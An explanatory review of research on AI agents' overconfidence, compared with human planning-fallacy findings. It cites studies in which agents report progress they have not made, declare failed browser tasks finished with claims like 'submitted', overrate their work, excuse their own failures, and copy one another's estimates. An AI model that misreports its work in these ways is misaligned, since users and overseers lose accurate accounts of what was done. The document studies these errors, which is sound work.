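Before starting, the models generally predicted almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts towards the actual outcome as they worked, but still overestimated it after the task ended. Their judgments of current progress worsened during the run. In the last third, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Early in a run, an agent can be right by reporting that nothing is complete, but later it has to check which steps worked and whether earlier results still hold.

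Some of the mistakes were simple. One agent, told to eat bread, picked up and ate an aubergine, then reported progress with 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread because the simulator interfered. It inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, though the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger had not changed.

These errors also affected agents' forecasts of the final outcome. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same step, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 points and the accuracy of the forecast fell by 27.3. But agents kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts predicted that every part of the task would succeed.

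The models' confidence was still informative. For forecasts made before a task began, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across the eight models, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues measured whether confidence was higher when a forecast was correct, and a correct forecast can predict partial failure. Their tasks also varied more obviously in difficulty, which may have made ranking easier.

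### Declaring a task finished

An agent also makes a judgment when it decides to stop. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, a benchmark paper from September 2026, Yin, Guan and colleagues compared what agents had done on a website when they declared a task finished with what they should have done by then. They built 519 tasks on seven websites and ran each task twice, once on the normal site and once on a version they had made harder with changes such as slow responses, decoy records and false confirmations. A competent user could detect each change and work around it.

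Six agents that read the pages as text completed 33% to 72% of the tasks on the normal sites. On the altered sites, their success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared finished had failed.

| Model | Success on altered sites | Share of "finished" runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 57% |
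| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 85% |

The four Gemini and GPT agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished, so their figures in the last column are essentially their failure rates, and their declarations gave almost no information about which runs had worked. The Claude agents declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but more than half of those had also failed.

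An agent may declare a run finished because it has run out of ideas, even if it doesn't claim to have succeeded. Yin and colleagues therefore also searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" and "submitted". Across nine agents, including three that worked from screenshots, these words appeared in about three quarters of the runs where the agent stopped with a required change missing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a shopping return, received a forged confirmation, and stopped without checking the order's status.

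The websites were deliberately misleading, so these figures do not measure how often agents wrongly stop in ordinary use. People coped better with the same kinds of changes. Their first-attempt success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on a subset of 140 tasks.

### Rating the finished work

An agent can also misjudge how good its work is. In August 2026 tests, coding agents rebuilt programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then predicted their scores out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, predicting scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50.

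Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10%, and gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This may be partly because its average score was 96.8, which left little room for overrating. Opus 5 was also asked for its rating in a separate question after the work, whereas Opus 4.8 gave its rating at the end of the same turn as the work. Opus 5 did overrate its worst result, which came from rebuilding the PHP programming language. On that task, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed scores of around 70, but the actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

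### Tokens and other costs

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues tested five models' forecasts of the resources they would still need to finish four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed web-style searches, software repairs, and running a simulated warehouse. The forecasts covered tokens for the first three, and money, simulated weeks and storage space for the warehouse. The researchers recorded each run, replayed it to the same model up to a given step, and asked for either a range for the resources still needed or a statement that the task had become impossible.

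In all 20 combinations of model and task, and at every stage of the run, the actual cost was above the predicted range more often than below it. Lin and colleagues counted the misses rather than averaging their size, so a few extremely expensive runs could not have caused this result. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the least biased.

The models' predicted ranges for remaining cost were also unreliable. In successful software repairs, the share of ranges that contained the true value varied by model, from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

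Before they start a task, agents also underestimate how many tokens it will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, published in April 2026, tested eight models, each of which attempted 500 software repairs four times and made three separate forecasts of token use for each repair. For every model, most forecasts were too low. The strongest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens.

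The bias was worst for input tokens, the ones that the model reads. At every round, the agent sends the model the whole history of the task again, so each new piece of text adds to the cost of all later rounds. Suppose that every round adds *g* tokens to the history and that the task takes *n* rounds. The model then reads a total of

*g* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per round, 20 rounds require 420,000 input tokens and 40 rounds require 1.64 million. An agent that expected 20 rounds but needed 40 would underestimate the text it writes by a factor of two and the text it reads by a factor of almost four.

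Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can approach the same task in very different ways. On average, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. This random variation makes forecasts less accurate, but it does not explain why most forecasts are too low.

The prompt contained a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. When the researchers removed it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 underestimated by even more, so the example had reduced the bias. The correlations between their forecasts and actual use also fell, to between 0.12 and 0.21.

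Forecasts can also be unreliable when agents are asked for a range. In *TokenCast*, the ranges GPT-5.4 gave at the start of a task were supposed to contain the actual token use 90% of the time, but did so 52.7% of the time.

Forecasting also uses tokens, because the agent explores the software before giving a number. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those of most other models.

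### Clock time

In April 2026, Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising a text or solving a puzzle. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

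Garikaparthi's summary that estimates were four to seven times too long applies only to the two commercial models. The two small open models usually underestimated, and their estimates had no reliable relationship with the actual times. OLMo's median estimate was 1.79 times the actual duration for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones. People also overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. A forecaster who gives roughly the same estimate every time will produce this pattern without knowing anything about the tasks.

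The models could identify which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, but these pairs were easy. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked more difficult was faster. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of those 11. This suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four models scored this badly, and the other three were close to chance on the same pairs.

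In August 2026, two commercial coding agents forecast how long they would take on much longer work. Anthropic's Claude Code ran Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. On the runs that scored at least 95%, Fable's forecasts were 3.1 times too long and Sol's were 9.9 times too long. Both overestimated short tasks the most, and some forecasts for the longest tasks were about right.

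In earlier runs on the program-rebuilding tasks, the averages were misleading about calibration. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. Each agent predicted nearly the same time for every task, and Claude's average was closer because its runs happened to last about that long. When one task took twice as long as another, Claude's forecast was only about 18% higher and GPT-5.5's about 14% higher. On Claude's runs of under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's on the same tasks.

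The size of the error also depends on when an agent stops working. In a later round of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after about half an hour almost regardless of the task, while Claude Opus 5 had a median run of 93 minutes. An agent that gives up early will seem to have overestimated how long it would take, even if its forecast was reasonable for finishing the job.

Models are no better at recalling how long a task took unless they can consult a record of the time. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o's answer was 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In six longer tasks with tools, its answer was 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes. In August, the coding agents were off by only a few percent when they could consult their full session logs, which contained many timestamps from files and tests. When the agents had only a transcript, removing every mention of time doubled their errors.

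### Opposite errors about work and time

People who expect less work also expect to finish sooner, so their optimism about effort usually comes with optimism about time. An agent can be optimistic about one and not the other, as GPT-5 was when it forecast tokens and time. In a single set of runs, GPT-5.5 was too pessimistic about time, predicting four times the actual duration, and then too optimistic when it rated the result.

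An agent can underestimate how much it will write and still overestimate how long the writing will take, because the time also depends on its speed. Suppose an agent expects to write 10,000 tokens in 10 minutes, which is about 17 tokens a second. If it actually writes 20,000 tokens at 80 a second, it will finish in just over 4 minutes. It expected half the actual work but more than twice the actual time, because it underestimated its own speed.

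Many remedies for human planning errors make people predict a later finish. An agent that already predicts an hour for a 15-minute task would become less accurate if it added a margin for delays, although the same margin might improve its token forecast. A remedy that makes an agent more cautious in general could therefore correct one estimate and worsen another.

### Newer and stronger models

More capable models are not consistently better at forecasting. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their scores on general benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence on the Python exercises fell steadily with capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The GPT and Llama families showed neither trend, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several models from those families. On the longer software repairs, models that reasoned before answering were no better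 at forecasting than the others, and were sometimes worse.

Cost forecasts are similarly mixed. Predicted token use correlated more strongly with actual use in each generation of Claude Sonnet from 3.7 to 4.5. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models tended to be more optimistic about the remaining cost, but that task success correlated only weakly with forecast quality (about 0.35). In the software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at judging whether a run could still succeed, and GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most reliable ranges.

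Among the newest models, a company's higher-tier model was not always better at self-assessment. In the simulated home, GPT-6.1 Terra's estimates of its progress and prospects were more accurate than GPT-6.1 Sol's, and Claude Haiku 5.5's were more accurate than Claude Sonnet 5.5's. In both pairs, the more accurate model also completed more tasks.

Overconfidence can also shrink from one generation to the next because models solve more tasks. If a later model gave its finished repairs the same estimated chances of success as GPT-5.2-Codex did, but solved 73% of the tasks, its overconfidence would be zero.

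## Whether agents' optimism has the same causes

Psychologists developed their remedies for people. The case for trying them on agents rests on an argument from analogy:

1. Agents make an error similar to the human one.
2. Similar errors have similar causes.
3. A remedy that acts on the cause in people will therefore act on it in agents.

Agents overestimate their chances of success and underestimate their token use, but most overestimate the time they need, so their errors only partly match people's. Similar errors can also have different causes, even among people. A manager who picks the lowest of several honest estimates will see the same kind of overrun as a planner who ignores how past projects went.

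A remedy that works for people can also work for agents whose optimism has a different cause. A time log, for example, helps a person who misremembers how long a job took, and it also helps an agent that has no memory of the job. But a shared cause doesn't guarantee that a remedy will work, since it can fail even in people. Students who had just written down their past finishing times stayed about as optimistic as everyone else. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy and guessing how it might fail, but only a test on agents can show whether it works for them.

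### Easy and hard tasks

People's optimism depends on how difficult the task is. Moore and Healy (2008) found that people underestimate their scores on easy quizzes and overestimate them on hard ones. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in three models from 2024, using science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models showed it too, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

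A smaller test with GPT-4o, on 100 questions from each of two sets, gives the clearest example.

| How GPT-4o gave its confidence | Easier set: correct | Easier set: confidence | Harder set: correct | Harder set: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together with each answer | 74% | 77% | 31% | 87% |
| As an expected score, after answering | 74% | 78% | 36% | 78% |
| As an expected score, without answering | 74% | 75% | 36% | 25% |

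After answering the questions, GPT-4o estimated its score at 78% on both sets. It looked well calibrated on the easier set only because its actual score there happened to be close to 78%.

Moore and Healy propose that people know only roughly how well they are doing, so their estimates stay close to a typical score. Suppose a forecaster starts from 80% and moves only a fifth of the way towards the true chance of success. An easy task with a true chance of 90% gets a forecast of 82%, which is slightly pessimistic, and a hard task with a true chance of 30% gets 70%, which is 40 points too optimistic. These errors occur even if the forecaster doesn't want either task to succeed.

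This may account for some of the optimism in tests of agents, because the tasks were hard. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed at most of their software repairs, so anyone who habitually forecast a 70% chance of success would have looked very overconfident.

The agent's own selection among fixes probably explains less. An agent that drafts several fixes and submits the one that looks best will tend to pick one it has overrated, much as the manager picks an estimate that is too low. But this cannot inflate forecasts that the agent makes before it has drafted any fix, and in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, those early forecasts were about as high as the later ones, or higher.

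### Attention to the plan

Students who thought aloud while forecasting talked mostly about their plans and seldom about what might go wrong. An agent judging its chances has similar material to work from: the task, the project's files and, after the work, a patch. Kaddour and colleagues report that their standard reviewers noted a patch's good points and rarely tried to prove it wrong, but they give no count to compare with the students' remarks.

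Answering a question may make a model less sensitive to its difficulty. GPT-4o predicted a score of 78% on the harder set when it answered the questions first and 25% when it did not. Its actual score was 36% in both cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering dominates the model's reasoning, so it falls back on a standard level of confidence. But some of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. When Llama 3 forecast its scores without answering, it became too cautious about easy questions, and its calibration error in college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 percentage points.

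Kahneman and Tversky argue that planners focus on the plan and ignore relevant experience they already have. An agent starting a new session usually has no list of its earlier tasks and results to ignore. A person may therefore need only a reason to use their past results, but an agent needs someone to supply its results first.

A model's training text, however, may include published success rates for earlier models on similar tasks. A model that could recite those rates and still forecast near-certain success would be closer to the human error. Kaddour and colleagues' results do not show whether this describes Gemini 3 Pro, the most confident of their three models.

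### Memory and the sense of time

People may be optimistic because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. An agent starting a new session has no past tasks to misremember. Even within a session, it may not see its own earlier forecasts. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes an arrangement in which the agent writes a confidence score and a reason at each step, but the harness leaves both out of the history it reads later. If such an agent's confidence falls from 70% to 50%, it has not changed its mind in the ordinary sense, because it can no longer see the 70%. Another arrangement keeps the scores and reasons in the history, so the agent can see whether its confidence has been falling.

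The closest parallel to faulty memory is agents' poor recall of how long they have worked. A common explanation is that a language model has no clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, show that this is only partly right, because a model can use the length of a text as a rough measure of time:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

In one experiment, six open models compared 300 pairs of chatbot replies that differed greatly in length and picked the reply in each pair that they judged had taken longer to write. The models were told that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. They chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when the prompt also included the token counts.

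So the models could rank durations, but to estimate one in seconds they would also need to know the speed. An agent can't tell its speed from its text unless the text contains timestamps. In tests of coding agents in August 2026, transcript length had a 0.91 correlation with actual running time, so an agent that knew its speed could have made a good estimate from length alone.

An idle agent writes nothing, so it can't use the length of its output to judge how much time has passed. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents work together on computers, agents judged elapsed time very accurately when they could see timestamps. The gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled across 6,070 pauses in which they chose to wait. These agents' main problem was the lack of a clock, rather than a biased memory that needs correcting, as in people.

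### Excuses for past failures

A planner can remember every past delay and still be optimistic by treating each one as a one-off. An agent in a new session has no failures of its own to explain away, but researchers have given models accounts of failures to see what the models attribute the failures to.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 200 accounts of failures that each had two plausible causes, such as faulty code and a vague request. Each model they tested read every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, and each time had to blame either the agent or its circumstances.

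In half of the accounts, an agent had been working for a person. In 22 out of 100 of these cases, GPT-5 excused the agent when playing it and blamed it when playing the auditor, and in one case it did the reverse. GPT-5.1 showed the self-excusing pattern in 5 cases and the reverse in 1, and blamed the agent in both roles in the other 94. In the remaining accounts, one agent had made a plan and another had carried it out. Each of the six models showed the self-excusing pattern in 23 to 31 out of 100 of these cases and the reverse in 3 to 10.

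Other results are a reason for caution. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examined chains of agents, divided among several companies, that had to trace a defect to its source. With three companies, GPT agents were right 13% of the time when the defect arose in their own company and 44% of the time when it arose in another. The gap came from the agents' positions in the chain, although it looked like self-excusing. An agent at the point where the defect entered saw it in its incoming material, so it blamed someone earlier. The gap disappeared when the comparison held position fixed, and accuracy varied just as widely in chains with only one company.

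*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, all working in pairs. It measured bias as the credit each participant took for a success minus the blame they accepted for a failure. The agents' bias was smaller than the people's, partly because the agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials.

The students mainly treated their own delays as one-offs, which is not quite the same as blaming outside circumstances. A model could accept full responsibility for a bug and still predict that the next repair will go well. Evidence that excuses cause optimism in agents would have to include the agent's forecast for the next repair.

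### What training rewards

People sometimes forecast an early finish because they want one, for example to get a tax refund sooner, or because they want to look capable. An agent has no refund to gain, but its training can favor confident statements without giving it anything like a wish.

Developers first train a model to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Training reduces the model's prediction error, so if raising or lowering all of its high probabilities would reduce the error, further training would do that. After this stage, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. They matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others.

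*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points but raised calibration error by 15.8. Those figures use the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, expected calibration error averaged about 0.39 before tuning and 0.61 after. Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before tuning, and tuning made it worse in all six models.

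*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one way this can happen. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores from the reward model.

Leng and colleagues attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when the answer was poor. Language models also gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training, whereas their scores had covered a wider range before it.

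An intervention supports the causal link. When Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer low confidence on poor answers, the models they trained with it were better calibrated. The data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the original preference for high confidence may have come from a related preference, such as one for an assured tone.

Right-or-wrong grading creates a different pressure by rewarding guesses. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails.

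They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

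Grading that rewards guesses encourages an agent to submit every patch, but the agent could still report that a patch has only a 30% chance of passing. The argument therefore explains more directly why agents submit doubtful work than why they forecast success.

But rewarding correct answers doesn't make the reported 30% accurate either. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training models on answers a program can check leaves them too confident when they are wrong. They argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration push the model in conflicting directions during training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) agrees that rewarding correct answers does not produce calibration, so developers have to train for it.

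This resembles self-presentation more than the other human causes, because an outside judge favors the confident answer. Asking a person for an estimate in private can reveal whether they have been exaggerating. A loose equivalent for a model is the probability it assigns to the word "true" when a prompt asks whether an answer is correct. In the tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, this probability had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.29, compared with 0.61 for stated percentages. But it was not always a better guide. For the smaller of the two Gemma models, the errors were 0.65 and 0.71. The gap may also mean only that models are bad at turning a probability into a written percentage, rather than anything like self-presentation.

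Nor does training always end in optimism. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its finished programs in the August 2026 tests.

### Estimates inherited from human text

Models learn from text in which people describe software projects in days and weeks. One programmer reported that Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that then took a day. If models simply repeated these durations, their estimates would be the same whether a person or an agent did the work.

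In an August 2026 experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were asked in 4,100 new sessions how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Both models' estimates for a human were three to four times as long as their estimates for themselves. Changing the verb from "complete" to "finish" shifted the estimates by only about 10%, so the gap was much larger than the effect of this small wording change.

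The gap grew with the size of the task. The models forecast that they would be no faster than a person on short tasks and roughly ten times as fast on long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, which runs programs written in Lua, Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, or about two years of full-time work. The main exception was tasks that required operating a desktop, where both models forecast that the human would be faster.

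So the models do not simply copy human durations. They may start from them and adjust too little, since their forecasts for themselves are still usually too long. The models' stated reasons fit this account, because they listed the technical steps and never mentioned that an AI agent would be doing them. But a model that understood the work and underestimated its own speed would make the same error. Telling the model its speed would help separate these explanations, because it should correct an underestimate of speed but might not correct too small an adjustment from human durations.

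Human text may also influence how much confidence models express. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models expressed more confidence as experts and less as laymen, although their accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 and Claude 3 also expressed less confidence when asked to answer as a woman. A developer who tells an agent that it is an expert engineer may therefore get higher forecasts of success without getting better work.

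### Judging one's own work and other people's

Comparing forecasts for one's own work with forecasts for someone else's can help separate the causes of optimism. Wishful thinking, excuses and self-presentation should mainly make forecasts for one's own work more optimistic, while missing data and a general habit of stating high confidence should affect forecasts for anyone's work. In the human tutorial experiment, people predicted that they would finish earlier than observers predicted they would.

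Kaddour and colleagues ran a small test, with a sample of 25, in which GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judged patches from both models. The last column gives the success rate of the model that wrote the patches, measured on the full set of 100 tasks.

| Judge | Author of the patches | Average estimate | Author's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 35% |
| GPT | Gemini | 51% | 22% |
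| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 22% |
| Gemini | GPT | 91% | 35% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's success rate on the full set of tasks was 13 points higher, so both models may have recognised the better work and exaggerated the difference, without GPT favoring its own. Both models' estimates were also far too high for each other's patches as well as their own, and a preference for one's own work cannot explain overconfidence about another model's.

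Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues controlled for answer quality by placing the same answer either in the model's part of a conversation or in the user's, then asking the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Across the six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the increase was 8 to 22 points.

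The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, even if they had not chosen it. In the main test, the researchers put each of four options in turn in the model's part of the conversation. Only one option could be right, so confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. The total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. Apparent authorship therefore explains part of the overconfidence, but much of it remained when the answers were attributed to the user.

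Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that this "ownership bias" arises because the model treats its apparent authorship of an answer as evidence that the answer is right, on the assumption that it would have written something else if it had been unsure. The bias therefore need not involve anything like pride. Their evidence comes from quiz questions and short problems, so the effect could be larger or smaller after hours of work on a task.

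Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that seeing its earlier answer can make a model stick to it. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. Across the kinds of advice they added, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, the model was almost perfectly calibrated when the first answer was hidden and overconfident by 21 points when it was visible.

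The same model gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose that it is 80% confident and that an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as the rule required. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37%. Someone defending an opinion would be more likely to dismiss the objection, so the model's tendency to stick to its visible answers only partly resembles the human tendency.

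The models' time forecasts for themselves and for others differed little when the other was a similar system. In the August 2026 experiment, both models forecast that they would be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent".

### Copying another agent's estimate

Agents that work together can also pick up estimates from one another. In the AI Village records, an agent that had acknowledged another model's time estimate gave a figure within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one incident, a model reported more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

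Collecting each agent's estimate privately, as Kahneman did with his textbook team, would keep agents from copying one another. Otherwise, three matching estimates may reflect only one agent's judgment. Agents may copy because they give too much weight to opposing advice, as the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments did, though those experiments used quiz answers instead of durations. Copying does not create optimism by itself, since it can spread pessimistic estimates just as easily.

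### The causes compared

| Possible cause | Evidence in people | Evidence in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the plan | Forecasters talk mostly about plans and seldom about problems | Reviewers rarely try to disprove a patch; GPT-4o was less overconfident when it did not answer first | Probably shared |
| Neglect of past outcomes | Students know their record but do not use it | A new session usually contains no record | Missing data more than neglect |
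| Faulty memory | People remember long tasks as shorter than they were | No memory of earlier sessions; poor sense of elapsed time without timestamps | Different cause |
| Excusing past failures | People see their own delays as temporary one-offs | Some models shift blame when playing the agent that failed; other tests found little or no effect | No evidence that it causes optimism |
| Wanting to finish early | Refunds and bonuses make forecasts more optimistic | No known counterpart; most time forecasts are too long | Unsupported |
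| Self-presentation | Mixed for personal tasks, stronger for public projects | Reward models prefer high stated confidence; rewards for correct answers do not teach calibration | Training supplies a counterpart |
| Choosing the lowest estimates | Chosen projects overrun even when estimates are honest | Forecasts are already high before an agent has a fix to choose | At most a small part |
| Limited sense of difficulty | People overestimate their scores on hard quizzes | Models' confidence changes even less with difficulty | Shared, and stronger in models |
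| Favoring one's own work | People predict earlier finishes than observers do | Models trust an answer more when it appears to be theirs, but also overrate other models' work | Partly shared, but not the main cause |
| Durations from human text | Not applicable | Models forecast shorter times for themselves than for people, but still too long | Plausible for time; specific to models |

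## Unpacking a task into its parts

A forecaster who studies a plan closely can still misjudge the task if the plan leaves things out. Unpacking means listing the parts of a task before estimating the whole. The forecaster still takes the inside view, because the information comes from the plan, but the plan is now more complete.

### Support theory and the first experiments

The idea comes from support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's 1994 account of probability judgment. It holds that an event seems more likely when its description names the forms it could take. *Bigger Not Better* (Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of death from natural causes. People judge it more likely when they estimate the chances of cancer, heart disease and other specific causes than when they give one overall estimate. The list reminds them of causes they had overlooked and makes the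 others more prominent.

In the theory, each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 3 and "unnatural causes" a support of 1, so the judged probability of a natural death is 75%. If cancer, heart disease and "other natural causes" are listed separately and each get a support of 2, their total is 6, and the judged probability rises to 6/7, or 86%.

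In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans applied this idea to time estimates. They asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and had some of them first list everyone they planned to buy for. Those who wrote the list predicted that they would need longer. Unpacking also reduced underestimates for other tasks, such as formatting a document, but it usually did not make forecasts better at distinguishing cases that would take longer from those that would take less time. Forecasts in these experiments were always too low without unpacking, so Kruger and Evans could not tell whether unpacking corrected low forecasts or simply raised all forecasts.

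Forsyth and Burt (2008) had people estimate each part separately and then added up the estimates. One of their experiments used small office tasks such as delivering letters and proofreading. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, estimates for groups of tasks were 2% and 5% too long, while the sums of separate estimates were 9% and 10% too long. In a second experiment, estimates for the whole were 13% and 26% too short, while the sums were 0% and 8% too short. Estimating the parts separately gave higher totals in both experiments, but more accurate ones only in the second.

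### Larger forecasts that are no more informative

Peetz and colleagues tested the same question with forecasts of personal spending. People often underestimate what they will spend in a week, but their predictions for a specific event are less biased. In each study, some participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the others listed them afterwards. All later reported what they had spent.

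| Spending on | Predicted without a list | Actual | Predicted after a list | Actual | Correlation without a list | Correlation after a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| A weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| A vacation | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| A week (last study) | $112 | $150 | $179 | $180 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
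| A chosen event | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The list raised the average forecast every time. It removed the bias for weekly spending but made people overestimate what they would spend on weekends, vacations and events. The correlation between predicted and actual spending fell in three of the five comparisons and rose in two, so the list did not consistently improve predictions of who would spend more.

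The contents of the lists help explain why. In the first study, people expected to buy an average of 3.8 items and bought 3.6, but only 1.8 of those purchases had been on their lists. The longer forecasts were therefore not based on an accurate picture of what people would buy that week.

These studies were small, and many participants dropped out. Of the 119 students who joined the first one, 53 did not complete the follow-up. Nobody was told in advance to track their spending, so the "actual" figures also depend on memory.

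### Which parts the list names

Listing a task's parts can even lower the time estimate. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014) asked 152 students how long they would need to format a plain dictionary entry to match a sample. Students given no list of parts estimated 8.5 minutes on average. When the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which are quick, the average was 6.2 minutes. When it mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow, the average was 12.7 minutes. After adjusting for computer skills, the drop for quick parts was statistically significant, but the rise for slow parts was not.

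Estimates also depended on whether the named part came early or late in the task. In a second experiment, students imagined getting ready for a date after a run. Their estimates averaged 74 minutes if the question mentioned taking off their running clothes, and 49 minutes if it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people imagine the steps after the named one in more detail than the steps before it. In a follow-up with 67 people, those reminded of the early step reported picturing the task more fully.

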